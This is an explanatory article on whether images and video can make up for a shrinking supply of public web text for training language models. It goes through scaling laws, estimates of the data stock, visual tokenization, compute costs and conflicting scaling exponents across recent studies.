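# Can images and video replace scarce text as training data for AI models?

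## Why text may run short and what a substitute would have to do

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that people wrote and put on the public web. Developers have improved them largely by building bigger models and training them on more text. The supply of public human text is finite, and researchers have tried since at least 2022 to estimate when training runs will use all of it. Images and video are an obvious source of more data because people upload both in great quantity and many current models already take them as input. Whether they can replace text depends on how scarce text is and on what counts as replacing it.

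### Tokens, loss and scaling laws

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token averages about 0.8 of a word. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts the next token in a passage. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that store what it has learned) to make the correct token more likely. Text loss is the average error of these predictions, so lower is better. Some papers report perplexity, which is the same measure on another scale.

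The amount of text in a token varies slightly between developers, because they use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model with particular strength in Korean, reports 12.5 trillion tokens of training data. The same data would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers in the report's comparison. Two models whose token counts differ by 20% may therefore have been trained on the same amount of data.

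A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to the size of the model and the amount of data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave the best-known one in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. A and B are constants, and the exponents α and β are both close to 0.3. More parameters shrink the middle term, and more data shrinks the last one.

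Researchers measure compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D of them. Hoffmann and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of compute, loss is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio researchers call compute-optimal. Substituting N = D/20 into the compute formula gives D = √(20C/6), where C is the compute. The compute-optimal amount of text therefore grows with the square root of compute, so a run with a hundred times as much compute needs ten times as many tokens.

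### How much public text exists

The most detailed estimate of the supply is in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, rewritten in 2024), by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, a group around the research organisation Epoch AI. The figures here come from the 2024 version. The group used the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, to approximate the indexed web. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Combining these central values gives about 440 trillion tokens, while a simulation over the full range of each input gives 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that uncertainty comes from the page count, which could plausibly be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

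Much of this text is useless for training, so the group lowered its estimate. Filtering experiments by other researchers suggested that developers can use between 10% and 40% of web text without much harm to performance, though this range is uncertain because the field has no accepted measure of data quality. The group also raised its estimate to account for repetition, since a model can keep learning from text it has already been trained on. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) had estimated that repetition can make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its size. Villalobos and colleagues cut the upper end to 5, because reaching 15 would take a very large number of inefficient passes through the data.

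*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), the summary that accompanied the revision, estimates the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The effective stock is what remains after filtering, plus the value of repeated passes. As a rough check, a fifth of 510 trillion, counted three times, is also about 300 trillion.

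To estimate demand, the group fitted a trend to about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 and found that training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year, with the largest at around 10 trillion tokens. They averaged this trend with a projection from future compute, using the square-root rule above. Their median estimate for when demand will meet supply is 2028, with an 80% confidence interval of 2026 to 2032. By 2028, a compute-optimal training run would use about 5 × 10^28 FLOP and some 400 trillion tokens.

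These dates assume that developers keep to 20 tokens per parameter, and many do not. A smaller model costs less to run for each user, so a developer who expects many users may choose fewer parameters and train on more text, which researchers call overtraining. Overtraining by a factor of 5 means 100 tokens per parameter, which takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same compute. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that developers would use the whole stock in 2027 at that rate, and in 2025 if they overtrained by a factor of 100. Meta overtrained Llama 3-70B by a factor of 10.

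These forecasts have changed before. The first version, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), predicted that high-quality language data would run out before 2026, with median dates in 2024. It assumed that good data was about half filtered web text and half curated material such as books and scientific papers, for a total of only about 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text can outperform curated collections, which raised the estimate of usable data fivefold. Allowing for repeated passes over the same data raised it by another factor of 2 to 5.

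### Where matters stand in 2026

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) again estimates the stock of public human text at 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens. It says training could plausibly exhaust this text before 2027, but elsewhere gives the looser date of "before 2030".

The token counts that developers have published since then fit the looser date better. Epoch AI's table of training sets lists 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in April 2024 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 a year later, a 2.4-fold increase that exactly matches the old trend. Another year on that trend would have brought training sets to about 86 trillion tokens. Instead, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion for the larger of its two models and 32 trillion for the smaller. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, also from 2026, used 27 trillion, according to akmaier in *Xiaomi at the Trillion-Parameter Table*. The exception in Epoch AI's table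 is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, at 150 trillion tokens. The table doesn't explain that figure, and every other entry is less than a quarter of it.

So the published counts have been roughly flat for more than a year, at about a tenth of the effective stock. To use the whole stock in 2028, developers would have to enlarge their training sets more than tenfold in two years, which looks unlikely for the companies that publish counts. Most companies that sell the strongest closed models don't publish counts, and their training sets may be larger.

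A flat count could be an early sign of shortage just as easily as a sign that text is plentiful. Most open datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate holds 130 trillion raw tokens. If filtering keeps 10% to 40% of those too, 13 to 52 trillion remain, and the recent training sets fall within that range. Those sets also contain code, repeated passages and text generated by other models, so they may not have used up the archive. But a developer who wants much more good human text now probably has to look beyond Common Crawl.

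This may be why people in the field disagree. Elon Musk has claimed that AI training has exhausted all human data, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has spoken of "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* quotes and disputes both. "Peak data" is a defensible description of the easily available archive, but Musk's claim is wrong by a wide margin if it means everything people have written. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) takes the middle position that limits on the quantity and quality of data already reduce what developers gain from larger pretraining runs, though newer methods kept the overall pace up in 2025. That is one author's judgement, not a new measurement, but it fits the flat counts.

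### Why a shortage would slow progress and not stop it

A developer who has run out of new text can still train a larger model on the same text. In the scaling formula, this shrinks the parameter term A/N^α but leaves the data term B/D^β unchanged. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the effect in a toy model with the dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens. The gains level off at about what a hundredfold increase in compute would bring if the developer had enough new text for compute-optimal scaling.

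That figure follows from the formula. At the compute-optimal point the two terms are about equal, so removing the parameter term cuts the reducible part of the loss roughly in half. With exponents near 0.3, getting the same reduction by scaling up parameters and tokens together takes about ten times as many of each, and hence a hundred times the compute. GPT-4 used about four orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-2. The hundredfold gain is a ceiling, though, and a developer would have to use much more than a hundred times the compute to come near it. The toy model also extrapolates the formula far beyond the runs to which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it, so the figure is accurate to within perhaps an order of magnitude.

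Some developers already have room to move in this direction. DeepSeek's smaller V4 model was trained on 32 trillion tokens and has 284 billion parameters, of which it uses 13 billion for any one token. That is about 113 tokens per parameter, or nearly 2,500 per active parameter. Both ratios are well above the older rule of 20, though neither measures overtraining precisely, because the rule comes from models that use every parameter for every token. For a developer in this position, the first effect of a text shortage would be models that cost more to run.

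Developers have ways to make up for scarce text besides using images and video. Models can write synthetic text to train later models. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, but less reliably elsewhere. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training procedure rewards success, needs little human text. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek turned tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems into trillions of tokens of training data for its R1 model. Better algorithms also learn more from the same data. Villalobos and colleagues expected remedies of this kind to overcome the shortage.

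### What a substitute would have to do

Any substitute has to be very large. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, a new source equal to the entire effective stock of text would postpone the shortage by less than ten months, and one ten times as large would postpone it by about two and a half years. In a similar calculation for private text, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps hold roughly a quadrillion tokens each. Adding both would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but would gravely violate users' privacy. Paying people to write is not feasible at this scale, since ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce only 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If training set sizes stay flat, as in recent counts, each new source would last longer than these figures suggest.

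The amount of image and video data is not enough to settle whether it could replace text, because it could do so in three senses that are easy to confuse. Suppose a model gets better at physics problems after training on recorded lectures. It may have learned from the lecturers' words, which a transcript would have supplied just as well. It may have learned something from the filmed experiments that helps with written problems. It may also have learned to predict how a pendulum swings, which could improve a robot's performance without ever improving exam answers.

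The most ambitious claim is that pixels themselves improve language ability. To support it, researchers would have to hold the text fixed, add images without captions or video without sound, and show that the model's loss on text falls. They would also need a comparison run that uses the same extra compute for a larger model or more passes through the text, since either also lowers the loss. If the visual data lowers it more, they can estimate how many new text tokens would have produced the same improvement, then divide by the number of visual tokens to get the value of one visual token in text tokens. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that an image, or a second of video, corresponds to about 30 text tokens, and on that basis judged the stock of both too small to prevent a shortage. But that rate is for counting data and does not measure what a language model learns from a picture.

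A more modest claim is that developers can recover the words in images and video from speech, captions and scanned pages. This produces ordinary text, so it does not require evidence that learning from pixels improves a model's language ability. Its value depends mainly on how many of the recovered words are new, since the same article or speech may already be on a web page. It also depends on the transcription error rate and on whether a model learns as much from a trillion recovered tokens as from a trillion tokens of filtered web text. Success would add a definite amount to the stock of text, but it would not be evidence about the value of the pixels themselves.

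Finally, video may teach abilities that text does not, such as predicting how objects move or how a scene will change when a robot acts on it. A test would support this if a model with video training did well on it and a text-only model with the same compute did badly, however much text about the subject it was trained on. Text loss would not be a suitable measure, because it might not change even if the model gained these abilities. Such a result would not ease the text shortage, but it would give developers another worthwhile use for compute. For this route to work, according to Epoch AI, training on visual data must improve valuable abilities in proportion to its scale.

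## How images and video are turned into tokens and what it costs to train on them

Images and video have no natural unit like the word, so developers have far more freedom in tokenizing them than in tokenizing text. They must choose how often to sample a video, how finely to divide each frame, and whether the model should learn to predict the pictures or only use them to predict words. These choices can change the token count of the same hour of video several hundredfold, while switching text tokenizers might change a token count by 20%.

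### From pixels to tokens

In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) at Meta and New York University studied native multimodal pretraining, which means training one model from scratch on text and visual data together instead of adding vision to a finished language model. They kept one frame from each second of video and resized it to 224 × 224 pixels. Most video has at least 24 frames a second, so this discards more than 95% of the frames, though neighbouring frames are usually almost identical.

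The next step is to cut each frame into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. A 224 × 224 frame contains 256 patches in a 16 × 16 grid, and each patch becomes one visual token. A patch consists of 588 numbers, because each of its 196 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value.

Language models process every token as a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The simplest way to get a vector from a patch is to multiply its 588 numbers by a matrix that the model learns during training. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) uses this method, as does *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

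Other developers first pass the image through an encoder, a separate network that is often already trained. Tong and colleagues mostly used SigLIP 2, an encoder that learned by matching images to captions. Its vectors capture what is in a picture but lose fine detail. In the group's layer-by-layer tests, a simple classifier correctly labeled 12.8% of ImageNet photographs using the first layer's output and 86.3% using the last layer's. Over the same layers, the fidelity of images rebuilt from the output fell from 29.6 to 20.9 decibels. Because SigLIP 2 learned from captions, a model that trains on its vectors gets some indirect help from text even when the video has no captions.

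A variational autoencoder, or VAE, is an encoder that learns to compress an image so that a decoder can rebuild it. It keeps more detail than SigLIP 2, but Tong and colleagues got better results with SigLIP 2 in both answering questions about images and generating them. A model may not need a separate encoder. Shukor and colleagues trained models from scratch with and without one and found no inherent advantage for the encoder at the same compute.

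All of these methods produce continuous vectors, but an image can also be turned into discrete codes. An image tokenizer compares the vector for each patch with a fixed list of vectors, called the codebook, and replaces that vector with the number of the closest entry. A developer can then add the codebook entries to the text vocabulary and treat an image as a sequence of tokens, like text. This loses detail, because a codebook with 8,192 entries gives at most 13 bits per token, while the 588 numbers in a raw patch take up 4,704 bits at the usual 8 bits each.

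### What the model has to predict

The training objective defines what counts as an error, so two models trained on the same visual tokens with different objectives can learn very different things.

Wu and colleagues and Shukor and colleagues both train their models to predict only text. The image tokens come first in the sequence as context, the model predicts the words that follow, and training ignores the model's outputs at the image positions. Errors in predicting a caption still change the parameters that process the image, so the model learns to pick out the visual information that helps it predict the words.

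*More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by training pairs of models on the same text in the same order. One model in each pair received the images, and the other received the same blank vector at every image position. The blank vectors raised the loss on text that accompanied images by about 3% at the smallest compute budget and 8% at the largest, so the models given images had clearly learned to use them. But a model trained this way learns from images only what helps it predict the accompanying text. Raw video without captions or a transcript produces no error under this objective, so it teaches the model nothing.

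Predicting the next visual code removes that limit because every visual token becomes a target. The model reads the codes for the patches so far and assigns a probability to every entry in the codebook, the same way it predicts the next text token. Meta's Chameleon and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's Emu3 both work this way. Each target is still only the tokenizer's approximation of the patch.

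Diffusion and flow matching, a close relative, work with continuous vectors. The training procedure mixes the clean vectors for a frame, z₀, with random noise, ε:

z_t = (1 − t)ε + t z₀

Training picks t at random between 0 and 1 for each frame. The model receives z_t, a mixture of the clean frame z₀ and noise ε, and predicts z₀ − ε, the direction from the noise to the clean frame. The loss is the squared error of that prediction. When t is near 0, the model sees almost pure noise, so it must infer the general layout from the caption or earlier frames. When t is near 1, only fine detail is missing. In Tong and colleagues' version, the model also sees only the noisy image when it predicts text that comes later in the sequence.

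A model can also predict a latent feature, meaning the vector that an encoder produces for a missing patch or a later frame. Meta's V-JEPA 2 learns from video roughly this way. The argument for this approach is that a good encoder leaves out details that are unpredictable and mostly useless, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. But the model can't learn anything the encoder has dropped.

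Strictly speaking, pixels are the training targets only when a developer applies diffusion to raw pixels. Visual codes and VAE vectors are compressed copies of the pixels, so for most purposes they can be treated as pixels. SigLIP 2 vectors resemble the pixels less closely. Tong and colleagues used flow matching to predict SigLIP 2 features, so their main setup combines diffusion with latent prediction. They also tried raw pixels, which gave worse generated images but came fairly close to SigLIP 2's results on questions about images.

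Their total loss is the text loss plus three times the visual loss, a weighting they chose to keep training stable. The text loss measures the probability the model gave to the correct token, while the visual loss is a squared distance between vectors, so there is no fixed rate for converting an improvement in one into an improvement in the other. A falling visual loss is therefore not evidence that the model is getting better at language.

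### The cost of an hour of video

One hour of video, sampled at one frame a second and cut into patches as above, gives 3,600 × 256 = 921,600 visual tokens. A person who talked through the whole hour at 160 words a minute would say 9,600 words, or about 12,000 text tokens. The frames produce about 77 times as many tokens as the speech.

With 100 billion active parameters, the 6 × N × D formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 921,600, or about 5.5 × 10^17 FLOP, for one pass over the frames. One pass over the transcript takes about 7 × 10^15. The choice of objective barely changes the compute required, but it greatly affects how many tokens the model is trained to predict. If the model predicts only text, 12,000 of the 933,600 tokens in the hour are targets, and each target takes 78 times as much compute as it would if the model trained on the transcript alone.

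At this rate, 36 million hours of video would yield 33 trillion tokens, as many as the larger DeepSeek-V4 model was trained on. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on that video once would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Research runs are much smaller. Tong and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion active parameters on 520 billion tokens of text and about as many of raw video. The video tokens correspond to some 560,000 hours of frames, including any repeats.

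The formula leaves out attention, the operation in which a model compares each token with the others in its sequence. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the sequence length. In a dense model with 100 billion parameters and vectors about 10,000 numbers long, attention adds about 3% to the computation for a 4,096-token sequence. If the whole hour of video were one sequence, attention would take more than seven times as much computation as everything else combined. Tong and colleagues used 4,096-token sequences, which have room for 15 complete frames, so their model never processed more than about 15 seconds of video at once. Training on such short sequences keeps the computation low but doesn't teach a model to follow a film.

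Some forms of attention need less compute. *Chimera* (Ge, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an image and video generation system from Adobe Research, replaces most of the attention layers with a type whose compute grows in proportion to length. With this and other changes to the network, it matched the training loss of a standard video model with 1.7 times less compute. A version that was also sparse, using only part of its parameters for each token, needed 7.3 times less.

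The same hour can give very different counts under other settings:

| Setup | Visual tokens per hour | FLOP at 100 billion active parameters | Visual tokens per text token of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame a second, 224 × 224, patches of 32 × 32 | 176,400 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 15 |
| 1 frame a second, 224 × 224, patches of 14 × 14 | 921,600 | 5.5 × 10^17 | 77 |
| 1 frame a second, 448 × 448, patches of 14 × 14 | 3.7 million | 2.2 × 10^18 | 307 |
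| 24 frames a second, 224 × 224, with video compression | 4.2 million | 2.5 × 10^18 | 353 |
| 24 frames a second, 224 × 224, patches of 14 × 14 | 22.1 million | 1.3 × 10^19 | 1,843 |
| 24 frames a second, 448 × 448, patches of 14 × 14 | 88.5 million | 5.3 × 10^19 | 7,373 |

The number of tokens rises in proportion to the frame rate and to the square of the resolution. Wu and colleagues use patches of 32 × 32 pixels. The row with compression assumes a video encoder like Chimera's, which merges four frames into one and each 8 × 8 block of pixels into one vector. It also assumes that those vectors are then grouped two by two. Together, these steps reduce the number of tokens about fivefold compared with separate frames at the same rate. The number of tokens in single images varies just as much. Ge and colleagues count roughly 65,000 tokens for one 4096 × 4096 image in 16 × 16 patches, as many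 as for four minutes of the example video.

The largest count in the table is 500 times the smallest, but the hour of video doesn't contain 500 times as much to learn. If a lecturer leaves a slide up for ten minutes, sampling 24 frames a second instead of one produces 14,400 copies of it instead of 600. Even at a fixed frame rate and resolution, the number of tokens also depends on how the visual information is divided into vectors. The VAEs that Tong and colleagues tested produce 1,024 vectors for a 256 × 256 image. To match the other encoders, the group joined each 2 × 2 block into one vector four times as long, which left 256 tokens and discarded nothing. The blank-vector models in *More Than Seeing* have as many image positions as their partners, but those positions contain no visual information.

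Trained models also vary in how much they gain from extra visual tokens. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models from two families, InternVL and QwenVL, on images from 224 pixels to 8K resolution. Both families improved by similar amounts with a larger language model, but their gains from more visual tokens differed sharply. Neither kind of scaling helped on a substantial share of the questions. The study tested models in use, and training may behave differently, but the difference between the families makes it hard to see how a visual token could have one fixed value.

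So anyone comparing a stock of video with a stock of text has to state the conversion rate. At Villalobos and colleagues' rate of 30 text tokens a second, the hour of video equals 108,000 tokens, about an eighth of the count in the worked example.

### How much data vision needs

Tong and colleagues found that the best balance between parameters and data is different for text and images. This makes it hard to choose a single size for a model trained on both.

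They measured the balance with the method that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for text. For each of several compute budgets C, they trained models of different sizes, giving the smaller models more tokens so that every run cost the same. They then found the size with the lowest loss and fitted two power laws across the budgets:

N_opt ∝ C^a and D_opt ∝ C^b, with a + b = 1

N_opt is the best number of parameters and D_opt the best number of tokens. If a and b are both 0.5, model size and data should grow at the same rate. A higher b means more of any extra compute should go to data.

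In dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the group found a = 0.47 and b = 0.53 for language, and a = 0.37 and b = 0.63 for vision. With a hundred times the compute, the best language model is therefore about 9 times larger and uses 11 times as much text, while the best vision model is only 5.5 times larger and uses 18 times as many visual tokens. Tong and colleagues call vision data-hungry for this reason, while language depends more on parameters.

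The exponents imply that the best number of tokens rises with N^(b/a), which is about N^1.70 for vision and N^1.13 for language. The ratio of visual data to text that a model needs therefore grows as N^0.57. Tong and colleagues calculate that this ratio is 14 times higher at 100 billion parameters than at 1 billion, and 51 times higher at 1 trillion. If a 1-billion-parameter model needed equal amounts of both, a 100-billion-parameter model would spend 93% of its training compute on visual tokens. The alternatives are to undertrain vision or to train on much more text than language needs, which is hardly feasible when text is scarce.

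These are long extrapolations. The group's comparisons end at about 10^21 FLOP, and training a 100-billion-parameter model on 20 text tokens per parameter takes over a thousand times as much compute for the text alone. The visual exponent also depends on the encoder. A model that starts from SigLIP 2 vectors doesn't have to learn to recognise edges and objects, which may partly explain why it needs relatively few parameters.

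### How mixture-of-experts models ease the conflict

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the largest block in each layer with many small ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The model can have very many parameters but use only a small part of them for each token, and that part determines the compute. This makes it possible to add the extra parameters needed for language without increasing the compute for every visual token.

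Tong and colleagues repeated their fits with models that had 16 times as many experts as they used for each token. The exponents were a = 0.41 and b = 0.59 for language, and a = 0.36 and b = 0.64 for vision, where a now refers to active parameters. The gap between language and vision halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. By the same calculation as before, the ratio of visual data to text would grow about 5-fold, instead of 14-fold, between 1 billion and 100 billion active parameters.

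The group also looked at how experts specialised in one of these models, which had 13.5 billion parameters, 1.5 billion of them active. Although the training procedure encouraged the model to use all experts equally, many more specialised in text than in images, which is consistent with the idea that language needs more parameters. The early layers consisted mostly of text experts, and the later ones had more experts that handled images or both images and text.

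But the gap narrowed mainly because the data exponent for language rose from 0.53 to 0.59, while the one for vision barely changed. A hundredfold increase in compute would now require 15 times as much text instead of 11 times, which is a drawback for a developer short of text. Sparse models may well be worth using anyway, because they perform better for the same compute. At 10^21 FLOP, the group's mixture-of-experts model reached a text perplexity of 12.3, compared with 13.3 for the dense one.

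### Where other studies agree and differ

Shukor and colleagues, from Sorbonne University and Apple, trained 457 multimodal models and found no such gap. Their dense models have a model-size exponent of 0.525 for text and 0.520 for image captions, and the average across all three of their data types is 0.526. This doesn't contradict Tong and colleagues, because these models output only text. The caption exponent describes how models improve at predicting words when an image is available, not how they learn to predict images.

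The two studies agree on sparse models. Shukor and colleagues' average exponent falls to 0.361 for model size and rises to 0.656 for data, again a shift towards more data. They also found that the model-size exponent was about 0.52 when captioned images made up 40% or 45% of the training data, compared with 0.57 to 0.58 when they made up 20% or 30%. Captioned images contain more image tokens than text tokens, so more images went with a greater need for data. The difference is small, though, compared with the standard deviation of 0.09 in the exponent when they refitted their law to random resamples of their models.

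The Tencent study points in the same direction. Wu and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters on 250 billion text tokens and up to 75 billion multimodal tokens, counting both images and their accompanying text. As the ratio of multimodal to text tokens rose from 0.1 to 0.3, the model-size exponent for the multimodal data fell from 0.686 to 0.622, and the data exponent rose from 0.314 to 0.378. The exponent for plain text stayed near 0.65. Here too the loss covers only text tokens, so the shift applies to predicting the words around images.

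The shift is also no bigger than the effect of changing the method. Wu and colleagues estimated their exponents in two ways, and both showed the same downward movement. But in *More Than Seeing*, which uses the same model sizes and amounts of data, the two methods give 0.649 and 0.578 for plain text from the same runs. That difference of 0.071 is slightly larger than the whole fall from 0.686 to 0.622. Replacing the images with blank vectors, by contrast, changed the first figure only to 0.645. (The effect on text loss itself belongs to the later discussion of language ability.)

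Ge and colleagues provide the closest comparison for the visual exponents because their model learns to predict compressed pixels. Their results disagree with Tong and colleagues' claim. They found a model-size exponent of 0.48 to 0.52 for images, which balances model size and data evenly, and of 0.53 to 0.56 for video, which slightly favours larger models. At the video exponents, a hundred times the compute would require about 8 times as much video, rather than 18 times as many visual tokens. The two groups used different encoders and architectures, and Chimera doesn't learn to write text, so it isn't clear from their papers which difference explains the disagreement.

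| Study | Type of model | What the loss measures | Model-size exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Dense | Text | 0.47 |
| Tong and colleagues | Dense | Images | 0.37 |
| Tong and colleagues | Mixture of experts | Text | 0.41 |
| Tong and colleagues | Mixture of experts | Images | 0.36 |
| Shukor and colleagues | Dense | Text, with and without images | 0.526 |
| Shukor and colleagues | Mixture of experts | Text, with and without images | 0.361 |
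| Wu and colleagues | Mixture of experts | Plain text | about 0.65 |
| Wu and colleagues | Mixture of experts | Text that accompanies images | 0.686 to 0.622 |
| Ge and colleagues | Mixture of experts | Images | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| Ge and colleagues | Mixture of experts | Video | 0.53 to 0.56 |

For sparse models that predict text, the exponent ranges from 0.36 to 0.65 across studies. That spread is nearly three times the widest gap Tong and colleagues found between vision and language, so comparing exponents within one study is much safer than comparing them across studies. Tong and colleagues' finding that vision needs more data is good evidence about models that learn text and SigLIP 2 features together at small scale. It is too early to treat it as a general law, and using its exponents to predict how much video a frontier model could usefully train on would be even riskier.

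## How much image and video data exists

Researchers estimate the stock of images and video by counting images and seconds of footage, then converting the counts into tokens. They now have several similar estimates of how many seconds of video YouTube holds. The amount of video on other sites and the number of public images are much less certain. The conversion rate is the least certain part of the estimate, because researchers have proposed rates from 2 to 290 text tokens per image or second of video.

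### The 2024 estimate, step by step

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stocks of image and video data in an appendix to the 2024 version of their paper. Their lower bound for an image was about 3 text tokens, based on an experiment with very small pictures. Their upper bound was the several hundred tokens that image encoders often use. Much of an encoder's output is probably redundant, so they took the geometric mean of the bounds (the square root of their product), which is 30 tokens per image for bounds of 3 and 300. This is a sensible middle value, but if the true rate were close to either bound, the total would be wrong by a factor of about ten.

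The group then multiplied by the number of photographs. People take about a trillion a year, so ten years at that rate makes 10 trillion photographs, or 300 trillion tokens. (The appendix gives "a couple trillion" a year, which would double the total, but a footnote puts the average at about 100 per person, or 0.8 trillion for the whole world.)

For video, the group started from YouTube's statement that people upload more than 500 hours every minute. That is about 0.95 trillion seconds a year, which they rounded to 1 trillion. They assumed that uploads had continued at this rate for ten years and that each second of video is worth 30 tokens, the same as a separate image. YouTube receives about 7% of internet traffic, so they divided by 0.07 to estimate the total for the whole internet. Their published total for video is 1,350 trillion tokens.

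Images and video would then come to 1,650 trillion tokens, about three times the 510 trillion tokens of unfiltered text on the indexed web.

### An inconsistency in the video figure

The published total of 1,350 trillion tokens doesn't follow from the stated inputs. Ten years of uploads at 500 hours a minute is 9.46 trillion seconds of video. At 30 tokens a second, YouTube alone would hold 284 trillion tokens, and dividing by 0.07 would give about 4,050 trillion for the internet. The appendix instead gives 100 trillion for YouTube. Seven percent of the published total is 94.5 trillion tokens, or almost exactly 10 for each of the 9.46 trillion seconds. The calculation therefore seems to have used 10 tokens a second rather than the 30 stated in the text. This explanation comes from arithmetic on the paper's inputs, not from a published correction.

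Either rate is defensible. According to a footnote in the same appendix, most of the useful information in a video may be in the speech, which can't exceed 4 or 5 tokens a second. The group therefore regarded 30 tokens a second as an upper bound.

The discrepancy would change the date of the shortage by only about a year. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, adding 1,650 trillion visual tokens to 510 trillion text tokens would postpone the shortage by about 1.6 years. With video at 4,050 trillion tokens, the delay would be about 2.6 years. Both figures assume that filtering removes the same share of text and visual data and that the conversion rates are right.

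The table shows how strongly the total depends on the rate:

| Tokens per second | Where the rate comes from | Ten years of YouTube uploads | Divided by 7% for the whole internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Continuous speech | 28 trillion | 405 trillion |
| 10 | The published total | 95 trillion | 1,350 trillion |
| 30 | The text of the appendix | 284 trillion | 4,050 trillion |
| 256 | One 224 × 224 frame a second in 14 × 14 patches | 2,420 trillion | 34,600 trillion |

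The last row counts the visual tokens a model has to process, not text equivalents. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on all 2,420 trillion tokens once would take about 1.45 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly 70 times the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. That would be 24,000 tokens per parameter, so by the standards of text the model would be far too small for the data. A model with 20 tokens per parameter would need about 1.8 × 10^30 FLOP, 35 times what Villalobos and colleagues expected for a run on the entire stock of text, so at this token rate compute would limit developers long before the supply of YouTube video did.

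### Dividing by YouTube's share of traffic

Dividing by 0.07 multiplies the YouTube figure by 14, which affects the total more than the choice between 10 and 30 tokens a second. The division is hard to justify because much of the other 93% of traffic goes to sites with little or no video of their own, such as search engines and shops. Villalobos and colleagues acknowledged that a site's share of video might not match its share of traffic. They also doubted that other platforms hold more varied and useful video than YouTube, which is a reason to use a smaller multiplier.

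The group used the same method for text on social media, but it gives only rough estimates. Dividing each platform's text by its share of traffic should give the same total for the whole web whichever platform they use, but the total is 140 trillion tokens using Reddit and 3,000 trillion using Facebook. The group describes these estimates as accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

The method implies that the internet holds about 135 trillion seconds of video, including 126 trillion outside YouTube. If the video outside YouTube were all 30-second clips, there would be 4.2 trillion of them, or about 500 for every person alive. Long livestreams could make up the same time with fewer files, but the estimate still looks several times too high for publicly viewable video.

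### Photographs taken and photographs published

The image estimate has a different flaw, because it counts all the photographs people take, not just the ones they publish. Most photographs stay on phones and in private accounts. For the 250 billion pages in Google's index to hold 10 trillion different pictures, each page would need, on average, 40 that appear nowhere else.

Instagram gives some idea of how many photographs people publish. According to figures elsewhere in the same paper, its users make about 66,000 posts a minute. That is 35 billion a year, or 350 billion over ten years. (The paper gives 100 million a year, which is close to the daily number.) Some posts contain several pictures or video, but the number of posts is only 3.5% of the 10 trillion photographs. At 30 tokens each, 350 billion pictures would be worth about 10 trillion text tokens.

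If one photograph in ten were public, the image stock would fall from 300 trillion to 30 trillion tokens. The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration, because nobody has randomly sampled the web's images as researchers have sampled YouTube. A full count would also include charts, drawings, screenshots and scanned pages. There may be few of these compared with photographs, but many contain text or explain something, so they could well be more useful to a language model than more holiday photos.

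### Epoch AI's estimate for 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated the totals again in a study of what could limit the size of training runs through 2030. It again assumed about 10 trillion images. For video, it used an early result from random sampling, which put YouTube at 14 billion videos with an average length of 615 seconds, or 8.6 trillion seconds in total. It rounded this up to 10 trillion seconds for the entire internet, arguing that the total was probably not much greater because YouTube had 7% of all internet traffic.

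Villalobos and colleagues had used the same 7% to multiply YouTube's video by 14. Two estimates from largely the same organisation, published within months of each other, therefore put the internet's video at 135 trillion and 10 trillion seconds. The lower estimate leaves only 1.4 trillion seconds for TikTok, Facebook and every other site, which seems too low. The true total is probably between the two, and closer to the lower one.

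Epoch AI's central conversion rate was 22 text tokens for an image or a second of video. It comes from an image tokenizer that turns a 256 × 256 picture into 32 codes, using a codebook with 2,048 entries. Each code takes 11 bits, while a token from a typical text vocabulary of 65,536 entries takes 16, so the 32 codes take as many bits as 22 text tokens.

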